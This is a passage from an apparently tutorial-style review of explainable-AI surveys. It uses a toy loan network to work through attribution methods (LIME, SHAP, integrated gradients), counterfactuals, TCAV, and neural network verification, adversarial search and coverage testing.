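- Transparent design: L(D) = c. A learner L produces a comprehensible predictor c directly from the data. The formula has no b because there is no black box to explain.

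Trepan, which Craven and colleagues published in 1996, is an early solution to the model explanation problem. It sends cases to a neural network, records the outputs and grows a decision tree that reproduces them. An ordinary tree learner runs short of data near the bottom of the tree because every split divides the remaining cases. Trepan avoids this because it can use the network to label as many new cases as it needs.

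The partial dependence plot is a common inspection tool. To see how debt affects the loan network's scores, an analyst gives every applicant in the dataset the same debt, averages their scores and repeats this for other amounts. If the dataset contains only applicants A and B, the average score is 1.4 at zero debt, 0.8 at a debt of 0.6, 0.5 at 0.8 and 0.1 at 1.0. Between 0.6 and 0.8 the curve falls at a rate of 1.5 per unit of debt, but A's score falls at a rate of 2, because the debt exceeds A's income, and B's falls at a rate of 1. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot shows this difference by drawing a separate curve for each applicant.

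Within each problem, Guidotti and colleagues group methods by the type of explanation (such as a tree, a set of rules or a saliency mask), the type of black box and the type of data. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) restates the four problems but groups the methods by data type, which suits readers looking for methods that work on tables, images or text.

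Classifying methods by problem lets users see what each method will give them. A lender who has to justify B's refusal, for instance, can go straight to outcome explanation methods. The definitions require the predictors c_g and c_l to imitate the black box but set no minimum fidelity, so a poor imitation still counts as an attempt at the same problem.

The scheme is less detailed about the access a method needs. Guidotti and colleagues record separately whether a method uses only the black box's outputs. Trepan does, so it would work on any classifier, although its designers presented it as a way to explain neural networks. Guidotti and colleagues also identify two questions but leave them aside because they found too little research on them: whether the investigator may query the black box at will and whether they know all the features it uses. Applicant B has one refusal letter and can't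 send the lender a thousand invented applications, so most of the methods in the survey are available to the lender or an auditor but not to B.

The inspection category is also broad. It contains partial dependence plots and integrated gradients, which have in common only that they don't build a predictor. Partial dependence plots describe a model's average behaviour, while integrated gradients explain one output at a time.

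### Barredo Arrieta's tree

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues arrange about 400 works in a tree with two branches, transparent models and post-hoc methods. They first split the post-hoc branch into model-agnostic methods and methods for particular models, such as tree ensembles, support vector machines and several kinds of neural network. They then sort the methods by the form of the explanation.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues recognise six forms of post-hoc explanation. Four are Lipton's: text, visualisation, local explanation and explanation by example. They add simplification, which builds a simpler model to resemble the original, and feature relevance, which gives each feature a score for its influence on the output. Breiman's importance measure for random forests is an example of feature relevance. It shuffles the values of one feature among cases that the trees did not train on and measures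 how much accuracy the forest loses.

This arrangement helps a developer who already has a model. A developer with a random forest can look under tree ensembles and see that researchers have mostly used simplification and feature relevance to explain them. The taxonomy also shows where a form of explanation is hard to produce. Few model-agnostic methods are purely visual, because there is little to draw when only inputs and outputs are available, and most of the visual methods display feature relevance scores.

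The label "model-agnostic" is unreliable in the survey by Barredo Arrieta and colleagues. They apply it to a saliency method that requires a differentiable image classifier, and to influence functions, which require gradients. Neither method would work if a vendor answered queries but kept the model secret.

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues' feature relevance category also includes methods with very different outputs. SHAP returns a number for each feature, influence functions point to training cases, and counterfactual methods return a changed input. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues acknowledge that a method can belong to several branches, depending on how one views it. Their second taxonomy, for deep learning, has separate groups for methods that explain how a network processes an input, methods that explain what information its internal representations hold, and models designed to explain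 themselves.

The tree does not take the audience into account, although the survey's definition of explainability begins with it: "Given a certain audience, explainability refers to the details and reasons a model gives". Barredo Arrieta and colleagues note that even logistic regression, which they class as transparent, may need a post-hoc visualisation when the readers are not experts. Whether a model falls on the transparent or the post-hoc side of the first split can therefore depend on the reader's training.

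### LIME

Neither scheme covers how a method arrives at its answer, and two methods in the same class can give different answers for the same case. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) present LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), one of the best-known post-hoc methods, as a way to explain any classifier's individual predictions by learning an interpretable model around each one.

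LIME creates variations of the case, asks the black box to score them, gives more weight to those that resemble the original, and fits a simple model to the scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a mathematical taxonomy, write the task as

minimise over g: Σ_z π(z) · (f(x_z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here z is a mask that says which features to keep, and x_z is the case with the other features replaced. The weight π(z) is larger for masks that change the case less. The simple model g is usually linear, and the penalty Ω(g) discourages it from using many features.

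Applicant B has an income of 0.8 and a debt of 1.0. If a missing feature becomes 0, there are only four masks:

| Income kept | Debt kept | Input | Network's score | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | (0.8, 1.0) | 0.4 | 1 |
| yes | no | (0.8, 0) | 1.6 | 0.5 |
| no | yes | (0, 1.0) | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| no | no | (0, 0) | 0 | 0.25 |

With these invented weights and no penalty, the best linear fit is g = 0.09 + 1.47·z1 − 1.13·z2, where z1 and z2 are 1 if income and debt are kept and 0 otherwise. The explanation would be the two coefficients, 1.47 for income and −1.13 for debt. The fit gives B a score of 0.42 instead of 0.4 because no linear model passes through all four points. If all four weights were equal, the coefficients would be 1.5 and −1.1.

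An analyst could instead vary B's income and debt slightly rather than remove them. Close to B, the network computes exactly 3·x1 − 2·x2, so the fitted weights would be 3 and −2. They would change again if the sample were wide enough to include applicants whose income exceeds their debt. The meaning of "local" therefore depends on how the analyst chooses and weights the variations.

LIME divides an image into patches of adjoining pixels, hides different combinations of them and reports the patches with the highest positive weights. There are too many combinations to try, so LIME draws a random sample. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies this sampling as a source of uncertainty in the explanation. Guidotti and colleagues also see a weakness in how LIME must convert every kind of data into a yes-or-no format that people are supposed to understand.

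LIME needs only the ability to query the black box. Its output is based on a simple model fitted to approximate the black box on a weighted sample of variations of the input. It doesn't describe how the black box behaves outside that sample or how it calculates its results.

### Shapley values and SHAP

Shapley values come from the theory of cooperative games, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. In an explanation, the features are the members and the model's output is what they earn together. The value function v(S) gives the output when only the features in the set S are present. For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is

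φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i: [|S|! · (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The first bracket is the probability that exactly the features in S come before feature i in a random order. The second bracket is the change in the output when i is added to S. A feature's Shapley value is therefore the average change in the output from adding it, taken over all possible orders of the features.

For B there are two orders, and the four scores in the table are enough to work them out:

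- If income arrives first, it raises the score from 0 to 1.6. Debt then lowers it from 1.6 to 0.4, a change of −1.2.
- If debt arrives first, it lowers the score from 0 to −1.0. Income then raises it from −1.0 to 0.4, a change of 1.4.

Income's Shapley value is the average of 1.6 and 1.4, which is 1.5. Debt's is the average of −1.2 and −1.0, which is −1.1. The two values add up to B's score of 0.4.

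Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only this formula meets four conditions. The values must add up to the total, features that always have the same effect get the same value, a feature that never changes the output gets zero, and the values for a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sum of their separate values. The proof explains much of the method's appeal, but it assumes a fixed value function and doesn't establish which one to use.

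SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), by Lundberg and Lee, brought Shapley values and several earlier methods into one framework. Because d features have 2ᵈ subsets, Sarpong and Commey consider an exact calculation generally infeasible for more than 20 features. KernelSHAP estimates the values with a regression like LIME's, using a particular set of weights and requiring an exact fit for the full case and the empty one. For B, it chooses the φ₁ and φ₂ that sum to 0.4 and best fit the scores 1.6 and −1.0, which again gives 1.5 and −1.1. The access required depends on the version of SHAP. KernelSHAP needs only queries, whereas TreeSHAP, which is exact and fast, uses the internal structure of a tree ensemble.

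The hardest choice is how to handle absent features. Setting them to 0 made the calculation for B depend on an applicant with no income and a debt of 1.0, and the lender may never have had such an applicant. An analyst can instead fill in values from other applicants (the interventional approach), but this may also create unrealistic combinations of values. The conditional approach uses only values that are plausible given the features that are present.

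The conditional approach has its own problem because it can credit a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model uses only income, and the dataset has a second column that always equals income. Knowing either column is enough to predict the output, so each gets half the credit. According to Sarpong and Commey, Janzing and colleagues recommend the interventional approach for almost all purposes because the conditional one confuses association with causation. Aas and colleagues take the opposite position for risk management, where they object to judging a model on cases that never occur. The choice matters for COMPAS because a conditional calculation could credit race with part of a score that the system had computed from age and criminal history.

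A Shapley value is meant to measure the average effect of adding a feature to the others, given a stated way of leaving features out. It does not predict what would happen if B paid off some debt.

### Gradients and integrated gradients

Gradient methods look at the slope of the model. At B, the gradient of the loan network is 3 for income and −2 for debt, so an increase of 0.01 in debt would lower the score by 0.02. Saliency maps display such slopes. Gradient times input multiplies each slope by the feature's value:

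- Income: 0.8 × 3 = 2.4
- Debt: 1.0 × (−2) = −2.0

These numbers also add up to 0.4, but they are much larger in magnitude than the Shapley values of 1.5 and −1.1 because the two methods define "contribution" differently. Gradient times input multiplies B's whole debt by the rate at B, where each extra unit of debt lowers the score by 2. But with B's income held at 0.8, the first 0.8 of debt lowers the score by only 1 per unit, and the higher rate applies only to the last 0.2. Shapley values average the effect of adding the whole debt at once with B's income and with no income.

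The slope at a single point can miss a feature's effect. Sarpong and Commey give the example of the function 1 − e^(−5x), which rises steeply from 0 and then levels off. At x = 1 its value is 0.993, but its slope is only 0.034. Gradient times input would therefore assign the feature little importance, even though the feature accounts for the whole output.

Integrated gradients solve this problem by averaging the slopes along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the case x. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), by Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, defines the contribution of feature i as

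IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input moves from the baseline to the case. For a picture classifier, the baseline might be a black image. In practice, software replaces the integral with an average over 20 to 300 points on the line. The contributions always add up to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. For 1 − e^(−5x), with a baseline of 0, the method correctly gives the feature 0.993.

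With a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give B the same numbers as gradient times input, 2.4 and −2.0. Every point on the line from (0, 0) to B has the same ratio of debt to income, so both ReLU units are active along the whole line and the slopes never change. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves that the two methods coincide for any network whose output scales with its input, so that doubling every feature doubles the score. The loan network has this property because it adds no constants inside its ReLU units. Gradient times input is therefore complete for the loan network, which is not linear, so Sarpong and Commey are too strict when they state that it is complete only for linear models.

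A small change to the network makes the two methods give different results. Suppose the penalty began only when debt exceeded income by more than 0.1, so that the second term became ReLU(x2 − x1 − 0.1). B's score would be 0.5, but the slopes at B would still be 3 and −2, so gradient times input would still add up to 0.4. Integrated gradients would average the slopes before and after the penalty starts, giving attributions of 2.0 for income and −1.5 for debt, which add up to the correct total of 0.5.

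Gradient times input and integrated gradients both need the model's gradients, which the owner of a neural network can compute easily but an outsider usually cannot. Gradient times input only multiplies each feature's current value by the current slope of the model's output with respect to that feature. Integrated gradients is meant to divide the difference in output between the case and a baseline among the features, so the result depends on the baseline.

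### Five choices behind an attribution

Zero is an odd baseline for B, who may not care how the network would score someone with no income and no debt. B might prefer to know why A was approved. With A as the baseline, the difference to explain is 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4. Income contributes 0.5, because B earns more than A, and debt contributes −0.9. Shapley values and integrated gradients give the same contributions in this case.

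| Method | Baseline | Income | Debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME, with the weights above | zero | 1.47 | −1.13 | 0.33 |
| Shapley values | zero | 1.5 | −1.1 | 0.4 |
| Gradient times input | zero | 2.4 | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | zero | 2.4 | −2.0 | 0.4 |
| Shapley values | applicant A | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 |
| Integrated gradients | applicant A | 0.5 | −0.9 | −0.4 |

All six rows describe the same output of the same network. Debt looks less important than income in the first four and more important in the last two. A lender who wanted to give debt as the main reason for the refusal could choose A as the baseline.

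Sarpong and Commey trace such differences to five choices. The value function defines what it means for a feature to be absent. The reference is the case or group of cases used for comparison. The path is the route along which a method adds up the gradients. The perturbation distribution determines which variations of a case count as its neighbours. Methods that pass the score backwards through a network also need a conservation rule, which determines how each unit's share is divided among its inputs.

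Layer-wise relevance propagation shows how a conservation rule works. B's score of 0.4 consists of 0.6 from the first ReLU unit and −0.2 from the second. The first unit's 0.6 is 1.6 from income minus 1.0 from debt. The second unit's −0.2 is 0.8 from income, which reduces the penalty, minus 1.0 from debt. Adding the parts gives 2.4 for income and −2.0 for debt, the same as gradient times input. Sarpong and Commey report that the two methods always give the same result for ReLU networks without constants when a standard rule applies to every layer.

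This classification is finer than the tree of Barredo Arrieta and colleagues, which puts every row of the table except LIME's under the label "feature relevance". Naming the five choices distinguishes between these rows and explains why the methods disagree so often. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. A correlation of 1 would mean that the methods ranked the features identically.

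Sarpong and Commey conclude that methods are comparable only if they share the same choices, and that otherwise "disagreement under different choices reflects the choices, not the model". The quoted claim goes slightly too far. If a model simply adds up separate effects of its features, Shapley values and integrated gradients with the same baseline must agree. Their disagreement about B at a baseline of zero therefore shows that the effect of debt in the network depends on income. Agreement does not prove that the features have separate effects. The two methods agree when A is the baseline, although the network is the same. They also agree in Sarpong and Commey's example, the model x1·x2 at the point (1, 1), where each feature gets ½ from a baseline of zero even though neither has any effect without the other.

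The numbers for B are all calculated correctly. To decide which is the best explanation, we have to test each one against a purpose, and none of the formulas includes such a test.

### Counterfactual explanations

Sarpong and Commey restrict their taxonomy to methods that divide an output among the inputs, which leaves out counterfactual explanations. These describe a change to the case that would have changed the decision, the kind of information the Court of Justice thought might help a refused customer.

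For B, the usual method is to search for an alternative x′ that solves

minimise d(x, x′) subject to f(x′) > 0.5

where d measures the distance between the two cases. Many programs instead minimise a weighted sum of the distance and the squared gap between f(x′) and the desired score. Close to B the score is 3·x1 − 2·x2, so it's easy to find solutions:

- With the same income, B would get the loan if the debt were just under 0.95 instead of 1.0.
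- With the same debt, B would get the loan if the income were just over 0.833 instead of 0.8.
- With ordinary straight-line distance, the nearest solution changes both a little, to an income of about 0.823 and a debt of about 0.985.

All three statements are true of the network, and which one B is told depends on the distance measure. If d is the sum of the changes, the search returns the rise in income, because 0.033 is less than 0.05. But B may find it far easier to repay some debt than to get a pay rise, and a useful distance measure would have to account for that.

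The search can work with queries alone, although gradients make it faster. It can also use the structure of a particular model. Both surveys describe a method for random forests that finds changes to a rejected case by following the tree paths that lead to acceptance. Searching a surrogate is riskier. For example, the simple loan rule would not help B, because it already approves the application.

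A counterfactual is a claim that the model would give a different decision for a certain input, and anyone who can query the model can check it. It doesn't show that the changed features were the most important ones or that the change is possible. It also doesn't guarantee B a loan next year, because the lender may have replaced the model by then.

### Concept activation vectors

TCAV, short for "testing with concept activation vectors", measures the influence of a concept that people have chosen, such as stripes in pictures of zebras. It proceeds as follows:

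1. An analyst collects pictures of stripes and a set of random pictures.
2. The network processes both sets, and the analyst records the activations in one hidden layer.
3. A linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to the boundary, pointing towards the stripes.
4. For each picture of a zebra, the analyst calculates S = ∇h(a) · v, where a stands for the picture's activations and h for the part of the network that turns them into a score for "zebra". S is positive if a small step towards "stripes" would raise the score.
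5. The TCAV score is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive.

The analyst repeats the procedure with other random pictures to check that the result is not due to chance.

In the loan network, the two ReLU units form the hidden layer, and the score is the first minus the second. Suppose the concept is "owes more than they earn". The second unit is active for exactly these applicants, so a classifier could separate them by that unit alone, which gives v = (0, 1). The gradient of the score with respect to the two units is (1, −1), so S = 1 × 0 + (−1) × 1 = −1 for every applicant. The TCAV score is therefore 0, which means moving towards the concept always lowers the loan score.

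This includes applicant A, who earns more than they owe and whose score contains no penalty. S measures how the network would respond to more of the concept, not whether the concept contributed to the decision. TCAV measures the network's sensitivity over a whole class of cases, so its output is more global than an attribution for B.

TCAV requires the network's hidden activations and gradients, together with examples of the concept. The network needs no special training, unlike a concept bottleneck model, but the direction v is not guaranteed to represent only the intended concept. If all the pictures of stripes were also black and white, v might partly represent a lack of colour.

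### Explanation by example

The remaining methods explain a model with cases instead of numbers. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define explanation by example as extracting representative cases that capture the relationships a model has found. Guidotti and colleagues discuss similar methods as prototype selection, most of them for transparent design. For handwritten digits, for instance, Bien and Tibshirani look for the smallest set of prototypes that gives every training case a nearby prototype of its own digit and none of another digit. Kim and colleagues add "criticisms", cases that the model fits badly, to show readers where the prototypes are misleading.

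An analyst can explain a trained network's prediction by finding known cases with similar hidden activations, as in Lipton's tumour example. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues describe a version that pairs a neural network with a nearest-neighbours model and uses feature weights from the network to find the known cases closest to the new one. Influence functions instead select cases by estimating how much a prediction would change if a particular training case had counted for slightly more or less during training.

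These methods need access to both the training data and the model's internals, and a bank or hospital may be unable to show an applicant or patient other people's records. Comparing only the inputs would remove the need for hidden activations, but the result would describe the dataset rather than the model.

A nearest example is a case that the network represents in a similar way, but the reader has to work out what the two cases have in common. For applicant A, with an income of 0.6 and a debt of 0.4, the network produces hidden values of 0.8 and 0. It produces the same values for an applicant with an income of 0.4 and no debt, and for another with an income of 0.7 and a debt of 0.6. The network therefore represents all three identically, although a loan officer comparing their files might not have grouped them together.

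## Huang's survey, with verification and testing beside interpretability

A lender can have a correct explanation of the loan network and still not know whether the network is safe to use. In *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018) treat explanation as one of two things people need before they can trust a network. They write this as "Trustworthiness = Certification + Explanation" and review 202 papers on the two.

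### Certification and explanation

Both terms come from established industries such as cars and aircraft. Before anyone uses a product, its manufacturer has to show an authority, such as the European Aviation Safety Agency, that the product meets a set of requirements. Explanation can happen at any time afterwards, for example when investigators report on something unexpected that the product did.

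Two kinds of work, formal verification and testing, can support a certificate. Testing takes less computation than verification and works on larger networks, but it proves nothing about untested inputs. Huang and colleagues discuss attack and defence separately. Attacks search for inputs that make a network fail, and defences prevent or detect such failures, but neither gives an authority clear evidence that the network is safe. Interpretability is the fourth part of the survey.

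The survey defines three kinds of explanation. An instance-wise explanation, such as LIME or layer-wise relevance propagation, turns one input into a simpler representation that helps a person understand the output. A model explanation is usually a surrogate, in which one function simplifies the inputs and another predicts the output from the simplified inputs. An information-flow explanation uses measures such as entropy to describe how information moves through a network's layers, to explain the result of training. All three definitions start from a neural network, so they don't cover rule lists or additive models.

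Huang and colleagues call an instance-wise explanation valid if people would rate it highly enough, though they admit that such ratings are hard to approximate. This tests plausibility in Jacovi and Goldberg's sense, so an unfaithful explanation could pass. Verification, the other half of the equation, has a very different standard because it requires a proof.

### Four strengths of guarantee

Huang and colleagues prefer to classify verification methods by the strength of the guarantee. The methods can also be grouped by algorithm, but they note that those groups may overlap. The table applies their four classes to all applicants whose income and debt each differ from applicant A's by at most 0.05. The lowest score among these applicants is 0.65, and the lender approves scores above 0.5.

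| Guarantee | What the method establishes | Example for applicants near A |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | The property holds, or here is a counterexample | The lender approves all of them |
| One-sided | A correct bound, possibly a loose one | No score is below 0.6 |
| Converging | Upper and lower bounds that close in on the true value | The lowest score is between 0.64 and 0.66 |
| Statistical | The probability that the property holds | The lender very probably approves all of them |

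A one-sided bound of 0.6 is enough to prove approval. A bound of 0.45 would neither prove nor rule out approval, because the true lowest score might be above or below 0.5.

A statistical guarantee allows for error, and the estimate behind it can be unsound. CLEVER, for example, samples a network's gradients to estimate how far an input can move before the network classifies it differently. Goodfellow objected that the result only approximates a lower bound on that distance, so the true distance could be smaller.

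Strong guarantees require a lot of computation. Exact verification is NP-complete, so no known algorithm is fast on every network. A method from 2010 handled networks with fewer than 10 neurons. By the time of the survey, methods with one-sided guarantees could handle about 10,000 hidden neurons, but the largest networks already had millions.

### Constraint solving

ACAS Xu advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. Researchers have long used a neural-network version of it, made up of 45 networks, to compare verifiers. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives their size as about 13,000 parameters, with five inputs. The inputs describe the positions and speeds of the two aircraft.

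An authority might require that a network never advise a sharp turn when the other aircraft is more than a certain distance away. Testing 100 values of each input would take ten billion runs and still leave gaps between the tested points, which a proof would cover. Doshi-Velez and Kim named aircraft collision avoidance as a system that does not need explanations, and such proofs are one way to justify relying on it.

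A constraint solver looks for a counterexample. For the applicants near A, it would try to find numbers that meet all of these conditions:

- 0.55 ≤ x1 ≤ 0.65 and 0.35 ≤ x2 ≤ 0.45
- v1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2) and v2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)
- v1 − v2 ≤ 0.5

A solution would be an applicant near A whom the lender refuses. If the solver proves that there is no solution, the lender approves everyone in the region.

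The ReLU units are the difficult part, because everything else is linear. Mixed integer linear programming, a standard technique for optimisation, handles each unit with an extra variable t that can only be 0 or 1. For the second unit, the constraints are

v2 ≥ x2 − x1, v2 ≥ 0, v2 ≤ x2 − x1 + M·t, v2 ≤ M·(1 − t)

where M is a very large number. If t is 0, they force v2 to equal x2 − x1, so the unit is on. If t is 1, they force v2 to be 0, so the unit is off. Reluplex, an early solver designed for neural networks, instead solves the linear constraints first and then repairs the ReLU units that have the wrong value, splitting the problem into cases where necessary.

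Two units have at most four combinations of on and off, but 300 units have more than 10⁹⁰. Solvers therefore try to rule out whole groups of combinations at once. In the loan network, the units cannot both be off unless income and debt are both zero. The other combinations give three formulas for the score:

- 2·x1 − x2 if only the first unit is on
- 3·x1 − 2·x2 if both are on
- x1 − x2 if only the second is on

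Debt has a negative weight in all three formulas, and the score does not jump where the model switches from one formula to another. More debt can therefore never raise any applicant's score. The lender has proved this for the whole model without testing any applicants.

### Bound propagation

A verifier can also work forward through the network and calculate the range of values that each unit can take. For applicants within 0.05 of A, the calculation is short:

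- Income is between 0.55 and 0.65, and debt is between 0.35 and 0.45.
- 2·x1 − x2 is between 1.10 − 0.45 = 0.65 and 1.30 − 0.35 = 0.95, so the first unit is always on.
- x2 − x1 is between 0.35 − 0.65 = −0.30 and 0.45 − 0.55 = −0.10, so the second unit is always off.
- The score is between 0.65 and 0.95.

The lower bound is above 0.5, which proves that the lender approves all of these applicants.

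If income and debt may each move by 0.15, the first unit's output is between 0.35 and 1.25 and the second's is between 0 and 0.10. The score is therefore at least 0.35 − 0.10 = 0.25. An applicant with an income of 0.45 and a debt of 0.55 scores exactly 0.25, and the lender refuses the loan. The low bound alone does not prove that anyone would be refused, because bounds can be loose.

The exact limit lies between these two results, at a change of 0.1 in each input. The worst case is always the lowest income combined with the highest debt, and its score first falls to 0.5 at that point. Huang and colleagues call the distance to the nearest failure the maximum safe radius.

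Neither result explains why A was approved. The proof does not show how much income or debt mattered, and the same result would hold for any network whose scores stayed in that range. The refused applicant shows one change that reverses the decision, but both inputs changed, so the lender cannot tell from this case how much each contributed.

Simple ranges become loose when the same input affects a result in several ways. Suppose the lender wants to know how far the network's score can differ from the simple rule 2·x1 − x2. Within 0.05 of A, both scores are between 0.65 and 0.95. Subtracting these ranges allows a difference of up to 0.30 in either direction, because it ignores the fact that both scores belong to the same applicant. The second unit is off, so the true difference is always zero.

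CROWN, a widely used method, avoids much of this loss by keeping a formula in terms of the inputs instead of a plain range. If a unit may be either on or off, CROWN encloses its output between two straight lines. In the larger region around A, the input to the second unit, u = x2 − x1, is between −0.5 and 0.1. The line (u + 0.5)/6 is never below ReLU(u) in that range, so the score is never below

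2·x1 − x2 − (x2 − x1 + 0.5)/6

This formula is linear, so its lowest value is at a corner of the region. With an income of 0.45 and a debt of 0.55, it gives 0.25, exactly the network's score. For A, it gives 0.75, slightly below the true score of 0.8.

In a deep network, such small losses accumulate from layer to layer. The verifier can then split the problem, for instance by treating a unit as on in one half and off in the other, and calculate tighter bounds for each half, a method called branch and bound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe how the winning program, α,β-CROWN, combines this method with bound propagation. The program adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bounds and includes each split's on-or-off assumption in the calculation.

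A branch-and-bound verifier does not fit neatly into any one category of Huang and colleagues' classification. Its bounds are one-sided, but it can give a deterministic answer if it splits the problem often enough. The survey cites a claim by Bunel and colleagues that constraint-solving methods are special cases of branch and bound.

### Verifiers in 2025 and 2026

α,β-CROWN won the annual competition for neural network verifiers in both 2025 and 2026. Eleven teams entered 13 programs in 2026, and the organisers set 3,618 problems. A correct answer earned 10 points and a wrong one cost 150, so one mistake cancelled 15 correct answers. The ACAS Xu networks were still in use, with 186 problems and an average time limit of just under two minutes.

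Vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University created in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, came second in 2026. The organisers can confirm a verifier's counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a claim that a property holds. According to Ladner and colleagues, the organisers treat such a claim as wrong only if another program produces a valid counterexample. The same rule applies to every entrant, whether people or an AI system wrote the code.

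Rounding is another problem, because verifiers usually reason about exact numbers while computers run networks with rounded ones. Huang and colleagues cite a report of several false results from Reluplex, possibly caused by rounding. In the loan network, for example, if A's income and debt may each move by exactly 0.1, the only refused applicant has 0.5 for both and scores exactly 0.5. A tiny upward rounding error would turn that refusal into an approval.

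Earlier competitions allowed a small tolerance in such cases. One program could prove a property while another presented a counterexample valid only within the tolerance, and both answers could count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample must meet the original conditions exactly before the organisers use it to reject another program's proof.

The number of parameters is only a rough guide to how hard a network is to verify. The largest network in the 2026 competition, the image classifier VGG16, has 138 million parameters. Kaulen and colleagues explain that some of its problems allow only one pixel to change, while others allow changes to all 150,528 input values. The organisers set only 18 problems for this network, and its inclusion does not mean that the programs could solve them all. Some other networks have up to 68 million parameters but only five inputs that can vary.

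Transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, are much harder to verify. The two image transformers in the competition have fewer than 80,000 parameters, and their designers kept them to two or three layers for that reason. Both classify only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly, and the problems allow each colour value to change by just 1/255. For larger networks, one of the competing programs offers a method that gives only probabilistic guarantees, the weakest class in Huang and colleagues' scheme.

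Some properties could not be verified in the competition because its standard format could not express them. The old version could not compare two runs of the same network, which the lender needs to do to check whether more debt ever raises a score. The 2026 version can, and the organisers added 50 such problems about ACAS Xu. These problems concern the network's output for given inputs. To prove that two aircraft stay apart, a verifier would also have to model how the aircraft move after each piece of advice and what the network then advises. Some programs can analyse such loops, but this competition does not test that ability.

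Other properties cannot be stated precisely. A car maker would like to prove that a network recognises every pedestrian, but no formula defines the set of all pictures of pedestrians. Verifiers can instead prove that small changes to a particular picture leave the classification unchanged. That is a much weaker claim, and it depends on someone having labelled the original picture correctly.

### Adversarial search

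An adversarial example is a slightly altered input that a network misclassifies, although a person would still classify it the same way as the original. Huang and colleagues show a green traffic light that a network classifies as red after a single pixel changes. In another case, rotating a picture of a car by at most 30 degrees and shifting it by at most three pixels made a classifier label it a dog.

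Random changes are an inefficient way to find such inputs. In the larger region around A, about 6.5% of possible applicants would be refused, so ten random tests would miss them all about half the time. Szegedy and colleagues found that adversarial images are far too sparse for random sampling to work well.

The fast gradient sign method uses the model's slopes instead. It moves every input by the same amount ε in whichever direction increases the error:

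r = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

Here r is the change to the input and J measures the error. At A, the score rises with income and falls with debt, so an attacker who wants a refusal lowers income and raises debt. With ε = 0.15, one step produces the refused applicant with an income of 0.45 and a debt of 0.55. With ε = 0.05, the altered applicant scores 0.65 and still gets the loan. A failed attack does not prove that every attack of the same size would fail, but here the bounds have already proved it.

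DeepFool looks for a small change to the input by treating the network as linear nearby and moving straight towards the decision boundary. For A, it would arrive at an income of 0.48 and a debt of 0.46, where the score is exactly 0.5. The same search produces counterfactual explanations, but those are used to show a person what would have to change, while an adversarial example is used as evidence of a fault.

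Whether a changed decision is a fault depends on which decision people think is right. The refused applicant near A has more debt than income, and a careful loan officer might refuse the loan too. For this reason, Huang and colleagues include human judgment in their definition of an adversarial example. In practice, programs treat any two sufficiently close inputs as deserving the same answer. This is reasonable for a picture with one altered pixel but less so for a loan application near the limit.

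Attacks also differ in the access they need. White-box attacks use the network's parameters, while black-box attacks only query it. Even an attacker without access may succeed, because adversarial examples designed for one network often fool another.

Developers can train a network on adversarial examples to make it more robust, but a stronger attack may still succeed. Certified defences include in the training a bound on the error that attacks can cause. Wong and Kolter trained a classifier of handwritten digits in this way and proved that its test error would stay below 5.8% for any attack that changed each pixel by less than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1.

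### What coverage measures

Software engineers often judge a set of tests by how much of a program it runs. Researchers have adapted the idea to neural networks, using the formula

coverage = test objectives met / all test objectives

The goal of neuron coverage is to activate every hidden unit at least once. The DeepXplore program searches for inputs that activate new units and make several networks disagree. Disagreement suggests that at least one network is wrong, so the tester does not need to know the correct answer.

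The loan network shows that full neuron coverage can take very little testing. Applicant B turns on both hidden units, so a test with B alone achieves 100% coverage, but it does not show how the network treats A or the refused applicants near A. Adding A and a third applicant with no income and a debt of 1.0 would cover every possible combination of on and off units, but these tests would still miss the refusals near A.

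Later criteria are more demanding. Ma and colleagues divide the range of each unit's output into sections and require tests that produce outputs in every section. They also count outputs above the unit's highest value in training. Surprise coverage compares a test's activations with those of the training data and requires a mix of familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

Sun and colleagues adapted a criterion from aviation software, where engineers must show that each condition can affect a decision on its own. In their version for networks, one unit in a layer must be on in one test and off in another, while the other units in that layer stay in the same state and a unit in the next layer switches. If approval counts as the next layer's "on" state, A and B are such a pair of tests for the second unit. That unit made the difference, because B would have been approved without its penalty.

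But the criterion only checks whether the other units are on or off, so their values may change. Applicant A and another with an income of 0.30 and a debt of 0.31 would also count as a pair. The second applicant scores 0.28 and would have scored only 0.29 without the penalty, so the second unit did not cause the refusal, but the test suite would still get credit for showing that it did.

Ma and colleagues defended their coverage criteria by showing that adding adversarial examples to a test set increased its coverage. This is weak evidence, because adding tests can never reduce coverage. A better experiment would compare test sets of equal size to see whether those with higher coverage find more faults. Huang and colleagues note that most of these techniques are simple adaptations of software testing and still need validation.

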